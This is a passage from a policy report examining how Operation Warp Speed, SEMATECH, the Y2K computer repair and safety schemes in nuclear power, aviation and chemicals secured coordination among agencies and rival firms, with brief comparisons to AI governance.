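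Vaccine makers normally test a vaccine in one trial after another, each larger than the last, and build up large-scale production late because most of that spending would be wasted if the vaccine failed. Under Warp Speed, companies overlapped the trials and began large-scale manufacturing before they had the results. The government took on much of the financial risk by promising $12.8 billion for development, manufacture or purchase of an initial 600 million doses before regulators had authorised any of them (GAO's *COVID-19* (2021)).

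Operation Warp Speed officials spread the money across six vaccines based on three technologies, two of which had never produced a licensed vaccine. Suppose, for illustration, that each vaccine had a 40% chance of working. With six independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. But vaccines of the same type might fail for the same reason. If both vaccines of each type always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, which shows why officials wanted different technologies as well as different companies. Each extra company raised the chance of success because only one had to succeed, whereas each extra participant in Oakland had lowered it because all of them had to agree.

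| Company | First production award, 2020 | When the government paid | Emergency authorisation by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | After authorisation, as doses arrived | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | As it reached milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | As it reached milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | As it reached milestones | None |
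| Novavax | $1.6 billion | As it reached milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | As it reached milestones | None |

Each of these awards covered 100 million doses. Moderna would earn an extra $3 a dose if regulators authorised its vaccine by the end of January 2021, which they did. The government could end the agreements if a vaccine failed, and it held options to buy more from companies that succeeded. By April 2021 it had raised its orders from Pfizer and Moderna to 300 million doses each.

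Federal development funding also gave officials access to the plants of the five companies that took it. Pfizer took none, and its agreement gave officials no right to observe production. When two manufacturing sites were short of staff, the government asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to fill in as quality controllers. It also used the Defense Production Act to put the vaccine makers' orders for materials ahead of other customers' orders. By early 2021, these priorities were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

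The contracts gave the government fewer rights than a buyer spending billions might expect. It did not own most of the underlying inventions. Five of the six companies each agreed that another firm could make its vaccine for the government if it went bankrupt or chose to stop making it. This did not apply if a company had quality problems or raised its price sharply, and officials doubted that moving production would always be worth the time.

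### The doses that arrived

GAO compared the programme's output with its targets while the work was going on.

| Target | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| First doses available by January 2021 | Health workers gave the first on 14 December 2020 |
| 300 million doses in all | Not met by February 2021 |
| 200 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by 31 March 2021 | Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January, about 32% |
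| The same 200 million | Companies had released 226 million by 29 March, including Janssen's |

A released dose had passed its quality checks but had not necessarily reached a clinic. The March total of 226 million includes Janssen's vaccine, which was not part of the 200 million target, so Pfizer and Moderna met their target unless Janssen supplied more than 26 million doses. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and clinics had reported giving 147.8 million.

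Warp Speed was late by some standards and remarkably fast by others. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) noted that regulators had authorised two vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, much faster than any earlier vaccine in the United States. But Slaoui had publicly promised a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. WGCU (2021), a public broadcaster, quoted a manufacturing consultant, John Avellanet, who said the companies could never have delivered that many in time. The official goal set a January deadline only for the first doses, so the programme met that deadline even though it missed Slaoui's widely heard promise.

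Operation Warp Speed managed production much better than vaccination. Vaccination depended on 64 states, territories and cities, which were not contractors with an agreed price and delivery date. Many state officials did not know how many doses they would receive or when, and the federal government left some local health departments out of its planning exercises. GAO had recommended a national distribution plan in September 2020. Before vaccinations began, the federal government had made only about $340 million available to help states and cities prepare, and it was due to award $140 million of that on 15 December 2020, the day after the first injection. By mid-March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion to the vaccine effort.

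Pfizer's success also complicates the case for public funding, because it was the first company to get authorisation and the government had paid nothing towards its development costs. Pfizer may still have moved faster because it had a guaranteed sale if the vaccine worked, so its agreement supports advance orders more than research funding. Nobody can say how fast the other companies would have moved without federal money, because the government funded five of them and there was no similar unfunded group to compare them with.

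The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, rather than the officials buying the vaccines, decided whether a vaccine could be used, and it applied a test set by law. Companies still had to study safety in small groups before they began large trials, and the first two authorisations relied on analyses with about two months of follow-up after volunteers' final dose. The FDA was not fully independent of Warp Speed, because it is part of HHS, one of the programme's two parent departments. But unlike NASA's council before the fire, it was not responsible for the delivery schedule.

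Operation Warp Speed also began with advantages that money could not have bought in a few months. Companies were adapting technologies they had already developed, and the Defense Department had awarded Moderna a research grant in 2013. Every government wanted a vaccine, so firms had a strong commercial reason to join. Warp Speed is therefore a much better example of how a buyer can speed up something companies want to sell than of how to get companies to do work that earns them nothing.

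### Fourteen chip firms and half the bill

SEMATECH began because American chip makers were losing their market to Japanese rivals, and the Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers. In 1987, 14 companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, agreed to share research on chip manufacturing. The department matched their contributions with up to $100 million a year, which gave SEMATECH an annual budget of about $200 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

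The government paid half of SEMATECH's costs but did not direct its members as NASA directed its contractors. SEMATECH could not make or sell chips, and it placed no limits on what members did in their own laboratories. Members could leave with two years' notice. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years. Executives told GAO that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through people working together.

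SEMATECH members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in chip sales would have paid 5%, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Small firms complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Foreign-owned firms could not join at first.

In its first few years, SEMATECH bought machines for its own production line, tried out new processes and passed the results to its members. From about 1990 it put more of its money into helping American equipment makers develop better machines. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million in 1989.

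SEMATECH's shift to supporting equipment suppliers helped all its members, because they depended on the same suppliers and could get better machines without giving away their own chip designs. Executives said they had begun buying more equipment from American firms as a result. However, three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced manufacturing processes and was handing out cash to equipment companies. The shift also helped firms that had never paid into SEMATECH. It had initially stopped suppliers from selling the equipment it helped develop to non-members for a year, but dropped that rule in late 1991 after suppliers and non-members objected.

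About 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce something usable within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. This focus on quick results made it easier for companies to justify their dues to shareholders, but it also makes SEMATECH's record a poor guide to whether rivals will jointly pay for research with a distant or uncertain benefit.

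### Did the members spend less on research?

The economists Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH had changed how much its members spent on research. They gave two possible reasons for firms to join. Under the "commitment" explanation, each firm avoids research that would also help its rivals, so the members all agree to pay for it, and total spending rises. Under the "sharing" explanation, the members had been paying for the same experiments, so they run each one once and share the results, and total spending falls without any loss of knowledge.

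One study compared SEMATECH members with non-members in a sample of 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes from year to year. Membership appeared to cut a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales. Across all members in the sample, that came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all 71 companies. The study concluded that the evidence better fitted the explanation that members were sharing research, and that such sharing gave the government no reason to pay. If members were saving $300 million a year, they could have covered the public's $100 million themselves.

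Only six of the 14 members were in the sample, however, because the others were mostly large companies whose main business was not chips. The members had also chosen to join, so they may have differed from non-members in ways the comparison did not account for. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 companies, five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

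Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the published study had swapped two sets of estimates and overstated one of them by a factor of 100, which turned an effect of almost nothing into one of about 1% of sales. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. After Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, the data still seemed to suggest that members had spent somewhat less, but the estimates were very uncertain and changed with the companies and years included.

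Their more important objection was that lower spending cannot show why companies joined or whether the subsidy was justified. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of the same preliminary research, then $40 million of their own to develop a product that would earn $90 million. Alone, each would spend $100 million and lose money, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $70 million and makes $20 million, so sharing alone raises their combined spending from nothing to $140 million. Flamm and Wang also pointed out that a joint commitment can lower spending when little of the benefit would have leaked to rivals.

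Many people in the industry credited SEMATECH with helping American chip makers recover in the 1990s. The dollar had also fallen sharply, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might explain most of the recovery. They could not detect a clear effect of SEMATECH membership on firms' investment or productivity.

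After federal funding ended in 1996, the remaining members kept paying, and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang considered this the only certain evidence about SEMATECH, because companies would not have kept buying something they thought was worthless. Their continued payments do not show whether the subsidy had been necessary. By 1996 the members had a working laboratory, trained staff and nine years of experience with each other, whereas in 1987 they had only a plan, and each would have had to trust its competitors to pay their share. The government's offer to match their money made joining cheaper when a company had the least evidence that the others would keep their word.

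## How did the Year 2000 computer repair reach every agency and firm in time?

In the late 1990s the US government had to get a fault repaired in computers across the country, most of which it neither owned nor paid for. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check. Congress created no new regulator, yet two weeks before the date federal agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready, and the country had only minor disruption at the new year.

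### A council without power over companies

In February 1998 President Bill Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen, a former senior official at OMB. The council could not order companies to act. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's committee on the problem, thought the council needed "actual power, authority, and accountability".

In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen describes letting each agency head choose any representative who could make decisions on the spot. One person could then give an agreement that might otherwise have needed several offices, an advantage Pressman and Wildavsky would have recognised.

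The council identified 25 sectors whose failure would cause serious trouble, from electricity to water treatment, and set up working groups led by federal agencies. The Federal Reserve led the work on finance, and the Energy Department led the work on utilities. National trade associations were supposed to reach individual firms, although many protested that they lobbied and wrote policy papers and had never organised operations. The groups eventually worked with more than 250 organisations, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

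Bennett's committee thought there was too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). Firms also put pressure on each other. Banks assessed whether telephone companies would be ready, telephone companies assessed the power industry, and the power industry assessed both.

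Koskinen also used embarrassment. He invited every state to send its Year 2000 coordinator to a meeting held with the National Governors' Association, expecting that any governor without a coordinator would quickly appoint one.

### Guides, quarterly reports and letter grades

GAO circulated a draft repair guide in February 1997, three months before agencies' first progress reports were due, but OMB's guidance on AI came after some of the duties that depended on it. GAO later added guides to testing and contingency planning. Under the testing guide, an agency prepared its test facilities, then tested each program, the programs together and the complete system. Finally, it tested the whole chain of organisations that delivered a service, because a benefit payment could still fail if a state's computer sent the wrong date to a federal one.

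From May 1997, OMB required the 24 largest agencies to report every quarter on their mission-critical systems, which they needed to do their main work. The percentages below come from OMB's reports, including its *5th Quarterly Report* (1998), and from GAO (1999).

| Date | Mission-critical systems reported ready | What else happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | Quarterly reports began |
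| February 1998 | 35% | Clinton created the council |
| May 1998 | 40% | A House subcommittee gave the government an F |
| August 1998 | 50% | The defense secretary called the fault a major threat to military readiness |
| February 1999 | 79% | Agencies had had access to emergency money since October |
| March 1999 | 92% | OMB's deadline for all systems; 11 agencies missed it |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | The subcommittee's last grade was a B+ |

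The early reports were too optimistic. In the first, no agency said it was behind schedule (Ferris, 1997, *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule*). Eight months later, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no central management for the repair, no complete list of critical systems and no schedule. The FAA then set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO considered its progress excellent.

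Representative Stephen Horn, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, gave agencies public letter grades based on their own reports. The grades depended mainly on the share of critical systems an agency had fixed and the share it expected to fix by March 1999. Nextgov's *Rep. Horn gives agencies 'F' for Y2K work* (1998) reported that in June 1998 Social Security got an A+ and six of the 24 agencies failed. One of the six was the Environmental Protection Agency, which had received a B the quarter before. By September, neither it nor the Transportation Department was among the six failing agencies (Government Executive, 1998). The Energy Department told GAO that the report cards had caught senior managers' attention. But the Justice Department fell from C- to D to F during 1998 and still got a D in the final round (Daté (1999), in *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies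 that still aren't ready*).

Horn's grades depended on what agencies told OMB. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. Auditors checked some of what agencies reported. GAO produced more than 160 reports and testimonies on the Year 2000 problem, and the Defense Department's internal auditors produced more than 200 reports.

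Agencies could also have raised their percentages by shortening the list of critical systems, which fell from 7,850 in February 1998 to 6,175 in December 1999. Even if every system that left the list had stayed unrepaired, about 79% of the original number would have been ready. The true figure was probably much higher, because agencies reported finishing more than 97% of their less important systems, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). Agencies still had to repair a system after reclassifying it as less important, whereas an agency that decides an AI system is not high-impact no longer has to apply the federal safeguards to it.

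Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the repair began. Agencies also had an obvious reason to list their systems, since any they overlooked might stop working on New Year's Day. An agency that leaves an AI tool off its public inventory usually faces no such consequence.

It is hard to say which measure helped most. The share of systems ready rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month between May 1997 and February 1998, and by about 4.8 between August 1998 and February 1999. The council and Horn's F for the government came between February and August 1998, and the emergency money followed in October. But agencies counted a system as ready only when they had finished it, so the share would probably have risen faster near the deadline anyway.

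In October 1998 Congress set aside $3.35 billion for Year 2000 emergencies. Once OMB had approved an agency's request, Congress had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems without this fund. By contrast, the Pentagon's components had no dedicated money for their 64 Responsible AI tasks.

### Protection for companies that shared what they knew

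Soon after Koskinen took the job, finance and telephone companies told him that their lawyers would not let them discuss the fault with competitors, because such talks might break antitrust law and a company that gave out wrong information in good faith might be sued. The US Congress reduced both risks in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998).

Under the act, anyone suing a company over a false statement about its readiness had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. If a company labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, opponents in a private lawsuit generally could not use it to prove that its contents were true. A manufacturer could therefore warn customers about a faulty product with less risk that they would use the warning to prove the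 fault in court.

Competitors could cooperate on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Federal agencies could also make special requests for information, but they could not publish the answers, pass them on or use them in a civil suit without the company's consent.

Congress gave companies much more legal protection for their statements about the fault than for the fault itself. Customers generally kept their rights under existing contracts, and regulators could still bring enforcement cases. The law also did not protect statements in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in securities lawsuits, so a company could not use it to mislead investors.

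The President's Council reported that big telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and that power industry leaders held regional conferences on faults and tests. Koskinen had lobbied for the law, so his council was not a neutral judge of its effects. But Bennett's committee found in February 1999 that most industries disclosed little about their readiness.

The bill needed unanimous consent because there was no time for hearings and debate. Koskinen told members of Congress that if they could do only one thing about the problem, it should be to pass this bill. No member objected, although trial lawyers and others disliked any limit on liability. In September 2026, one senator's objection blocked an AI safety bill under the same procedure.

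### Telling investors

The SEC used its existing power to require companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about anything likely to have a material effect on the business. Its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) explained how this requirement applied to the date fault. A company had to report on the problem if it had not finished assessing it, or if the consequences would be material without repairs, so a company that had done nothing could not stay silent by claiming it knew of no problem. The report had to describe the company's readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans.

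Officials had been issuing informal guidance since 1997. The phrase "Year 2000" appeared in 10% of annual reports from early that year and in 70% by 1998. But SEC staff read the filings of 1,023 companies and found that many lacked the detail investors would expect. The commission's chairman then wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies (SEC's *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998)). The disclosure rule probably did more to make executives ask about the problem than to give investors a reliable picture of it.

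### Was the effort excessive?

In 1997, federal agencies expected to spend $2.8 billion on the repair. By December 1999, their estimate was $8.38 billion, excluding replacements they would have made anyway. The whole country spent about $100 billion, according to the US Department of Commerce. Koskinen estimated the worldwide cost at about $200 billion, though other estimates were $500 billion or more.

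The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the worldwide Y2K spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. His main evidence, given in *Mini Y2K on the way*, is that countries where people did almost nothing came through unharmed. If the danger had been as great as governments claimed, those countries should have suffered badly.

In the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), Koskinen said that many of these countries had little to repair because their power stations and telephone networks still used analogue equipment that did not depend on the date. Late starters also learned from early ones. For example, engineers had feared that lifts would stop, but after about a year of testing they found that lifts were safe. Delegates from about 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998 to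 share such findings, and delegates from about 170 countries met the following June.

The Senate committee added that some countries had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Others had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, or had switched to manual operation over the new year. Governments also had little reason to admit failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

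These replies work better for poor countries than for rich ones. The committee noted that the United States had spent more per head than Italy and Spain, neither of which suffered a major breakdown. The United States was more computerised and its systems were more closely connected, but nobody has measured how much of the spending gap this explains. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin complained that researchers had done almost no serious evaluation of the problem or of the alternatives.

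Errors in claims to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, show on a small scale what happened without repairs. By mid-February 2000, 872 healthcare providers and other submitters had sent in at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems. The date fault was real, but in these cases the result was returned claims. Far more people would have noticed if the computers that paid Medicare's claims had failed in the same way.

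The sensible amount of repair therefore depended on the size of the organisation. Suppose a shop could fix its till in advance for $5,000, or wait and face a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $10,000. Waiting would cost $2,000 on average, so the shop should wait. A large bank had millions of lines of code that would take several years to repair, so it could not wait for a failure before starting. Quiggin notes that an American review, which judged the programme a success, also concluded that small businesses had been right to wait.

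Some of the spending was based on a bad forecast. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. A year later the estimate was 0.001%. But the lower estimate came from testing the chips, so nobody could have used it to avoid paying for those tests.

Most people who defend the effort ran it or worked on it, and they had reason to spend too much. Koskinen remarked that no manager whose systems failed in January 2000 could have defended the failure by pointing to the money saved. The evidence that agencies and large firms made the repairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they spent the right amount.

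### A date nobody could move

Koskinen's council had three advantages that other coordinating offices rarely have. One was a fixed date. The Australian Treasury pointed out that, unlike most economic shocks, this one would come at a precisely known time (The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). Officials and legislators can postpone deadlines in an AI order, a company accord or the EU's AI Act, but nobody could postpone 1 January 2000. Eleven agencies missed an interim deadline in March 1999, but they still had nine months to finish.

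Engineers could also test for the fault by setting a system's clock forward and running it. Competent testers would usually agree on whether a payroll program worked, so OMB could ask agencies what percentage of their systems were ready, and auditors could check the answer. Horn's grades would have meant much less if each agency had used its own definition of "ready".

Finally, an organisation that ignored the problem would usually suffer for it. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said her colleagues realised that programmes would stop and managers would be held accountable (Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000)). A bank that skipped the date repair might have saved money in 1998, but it could have been unable to calculate what its customers owed in 2000. If it understood this risk, it had reason to make the repair even without a regulator to punish it. In the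 game with two AI firms, by contrast, each gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

Phillimore and Davison's *A precautionary tale* observes that the governments and corporations behind the repair routinely opposed similar precautions against environmental dangers such as global warming. Much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, often years later. Some of the harm from the date fault would also have fallen on others, since a bank that had repaired its own computers still needed electricity and telephones. Koskinen's working groups and the tests across organisations were most useful for these connections, where a firm's own interest might not have been enough to prompt repairs.

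## What made rival firms keep safety promises in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals?

A company may neglect safety at a reactor, an airline or a chemical plant for decades without an accident, whereas one that ignored the Year 2000 fault would usually have suffered on a known date. When an accident does happen, the company's competitors often suffer too. After disasters in these three industries, rival American companies agreed to schemes for operating more safely. Safety improved most clearly in nuclear power and aviation, but it is hard to prove that the schemes were the cause. The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, is easier to test because many companies did not join, and its results are mixed.

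### Nuclear power's peer inspectors

In 1979 part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict regulation, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

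INPO's founding chairman said that each company with a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee" (Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of an accident somewhere would be about 4.9% a year. An owner whose own two reactors could never fail would still face a chance of about 4.8% from the other 98. If one accident could turn the public against every plant, that owner had good reason to pay for inspections of the others.

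In 2010 INPO was inspecting each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks analysing the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more weeks writing and reviewing their report. Visiting engineers know where to look for problems, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. They may also be tempted to go easy on a plant whose staff could one day inspect theirs, which is one reason to have permanent inspectors on the team.

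Between inspections, members send INPO operating data every month and report notable events, within six working days in the most urgent cases. INPO then warns the other plants. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, members must act on the recommendations in INPO's two most serious kinds of warning, and inspectors check whether they have.

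### Grades, premiums and the regulator

INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and reads the scores to its members' chief executives at a private meeting. It cannot fine a poor performer, but an executive has to hear the score in front of people whose businesses depend on that plant. If a company still doesn't comply, INPO's leaders can go to the company's board of directors or call its managers before INPO's board. They can also give a plant "Special Focus" status and require it to take steps to recover.

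*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's recommended practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger critical of government inspectors, argues that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that reactor owners effectively insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability.

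Safe operation also saves utilities money, whereas a firm in the two-firm game always gains by breaking its promise. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so they had less reason than most companies to cut corners to beat a rival.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can penalize companies when self-policing fails. It runs its own inspections and receives some of INPO's data. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO can therefore keep its findings private while a company cooperates, and the company knows that INPO could give them to the NRC.

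The combination has kept firms from leaving INPO. According to INPO, every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

No American nuclear plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an accident every year, the industry would have about a 14% chance of going 40 years without one. Records of everyday performance are more useful because shutdowns and equipment failures happen much more often.

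| Period | Performance of American reactors |
|---|---|
| 1980 | The average reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum output |
| 1999–2003 | Serious failures of main generators doubled, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five |
| From 2004 | INPO sent teams to review generators, and stopped once performance had improved |
| 2017–2018 | INPO made more than 20 visits about basic operator errors, and later reported lasting improvement |
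| 2024 | INPO found that emergency shutdowns were getting worse again |
| 2025 | 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's best category |

In the 2025 ratings, five reactors were one category below the rest (Nuclear News, *Power & Operations*, 2026). None was in the lowest three categories, the last of which requires a shutdown (NRC). American plants now produce more than 90% of their maximum output on average (GAO, *Nuclear Power*).

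The generator reviews show INPO at its best. Its staff noticed a trend across many plants, sent specialists, and moved them elsewhere when the trend reversed. But the reviews began only after the failures had doubled. INPO also started inspecting reactor cooling systems for corrosion in 2003, after leaks had damaged parts of them at several plants.

It is hard to say how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a scheme at the same time, leaving few outsiders for comparison. The NRC was also regulating the same plants. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model cannot replace a comparison group. Place himself gives the utilities' own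 teams most of the credit (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

### Aviation's 80% target

After fatal crashes in 1996, the Clinton White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997 the commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). Government and industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The aviation regulator, the FAA, belonged to the team, whereas in nuclear power the industry body, INPO, is separate from the regulator, the NRC.

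Airlines, pilots' unions and officials chose the remedies together. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, describes joint analysis teams that studied the causes of a particular kind of accident and joint implementation teams that worked out how to put the remedies into practice. The teams worked on crashes during landing, collisions in the air and on runways, and cases in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Because everyone had helped choose the remedies, an airline could accept them without worrying that a competitor had designed them for its own benefit.

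GAO reported in *Aviation Safety* (2000) that the problems the programme had chosen accounted for more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. Choosing the problems behind most fatal accidents was sensible, but it left little room for failure. If the share was 78%, the team could have eliminated all of those accidents and still missed the target without some improvement elsewhere. For private flying, where there are far more operators to persuade, the programme aimed for a cut of only about 20%.

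The team first studied past crashes. As these became rarer, it turned to warning signs in everyday flights. A shared system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pools data from many airlines. If ten airlines each had one similar near miss, each might put it down to bad luck, but the ten reports together would suggest a common cause.

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The original goal was about the rate of fatal accidents, which, unlike passengers' risk, counts a crash that kills one passenger the same as one that kills everyone on board.

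The team deserves only part of the credit. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, attributed the 83% fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Flying was also already getting safer. Between 1955 and 1991 the number of flights grew at least tenfold, while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five. Accidents per flight therefore fell by about 9% a year, a pace that would have cut the risk by roughly 60% in ten years without a new team. The comparison is crude because it uses a different measure and an average over 36 years. If progress had slowed by the 1990s, the team contributed more than this comparison suggests.

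The next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single one can decide whether the industry appears to have met its target, so near-miss data matter more as the industry gets safer.

FAA inspectors back this up by checking whether each airline has considered the risks identified by the team and through the shared data. They can increase their surveillance of an airline that has not. The airline must assess the risk and take appropriate action, but it can choose a different remedy. This is stricter than asking for a promise but more flexible than ordering every airline to fit the same equipment.

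### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

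The programme had six codes containing more than 100 practices, such as telling neighbours about a plant's risks. Companies had to reduce their waste, but each chose its own target. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that did not comply, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

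King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. Federal law required the plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total they would expect for a plant of its size and type of business.

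Companies that joined were already polluting more than similar companies that stayed out. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, which King and Lenox attributed to companies using the programme as cover. But when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that had joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and members may also have improved in ways the data did not capture. The safest conclusion is that nobody could detect a benefit from membership.

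Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had relied on poor figures for changes in output. They found that a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They also tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't, by predicting membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants, which should have little direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. With data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The method assumes that companies do not share cleaner techniques between plants, which may not be true.

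The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show fewer accidents.

Membership could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and stop its production, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if nobody checks. Cutting legal emissions costs the company money and mostly benefits the neighbours.

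### What outside certification changed

The association later required members to bring in independent auditors, starting in 2005, and to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. If weak checking had been the programme's main problem, members' results should then have improved relative to other companies'.

Two studies tested for that improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both studies tested what certification added, so their results do not contradict the earlier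 finding that membership reduced accidents.

The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not certify how much it emitted. A company could pass by setting a modest goal, recording its progress and holding the required meetings. Bromley and Powell would call this means-ends decoupling, because a company could follow the rule without polluting any less.

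King himself was more positive in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), where he welcomed the industry's decision to add outside verification and a way of disciplining members. He also cited newer research in which members were more likely to have systems that reduced toxic waste. But he and his colleagues published that research in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured the effect of the change.

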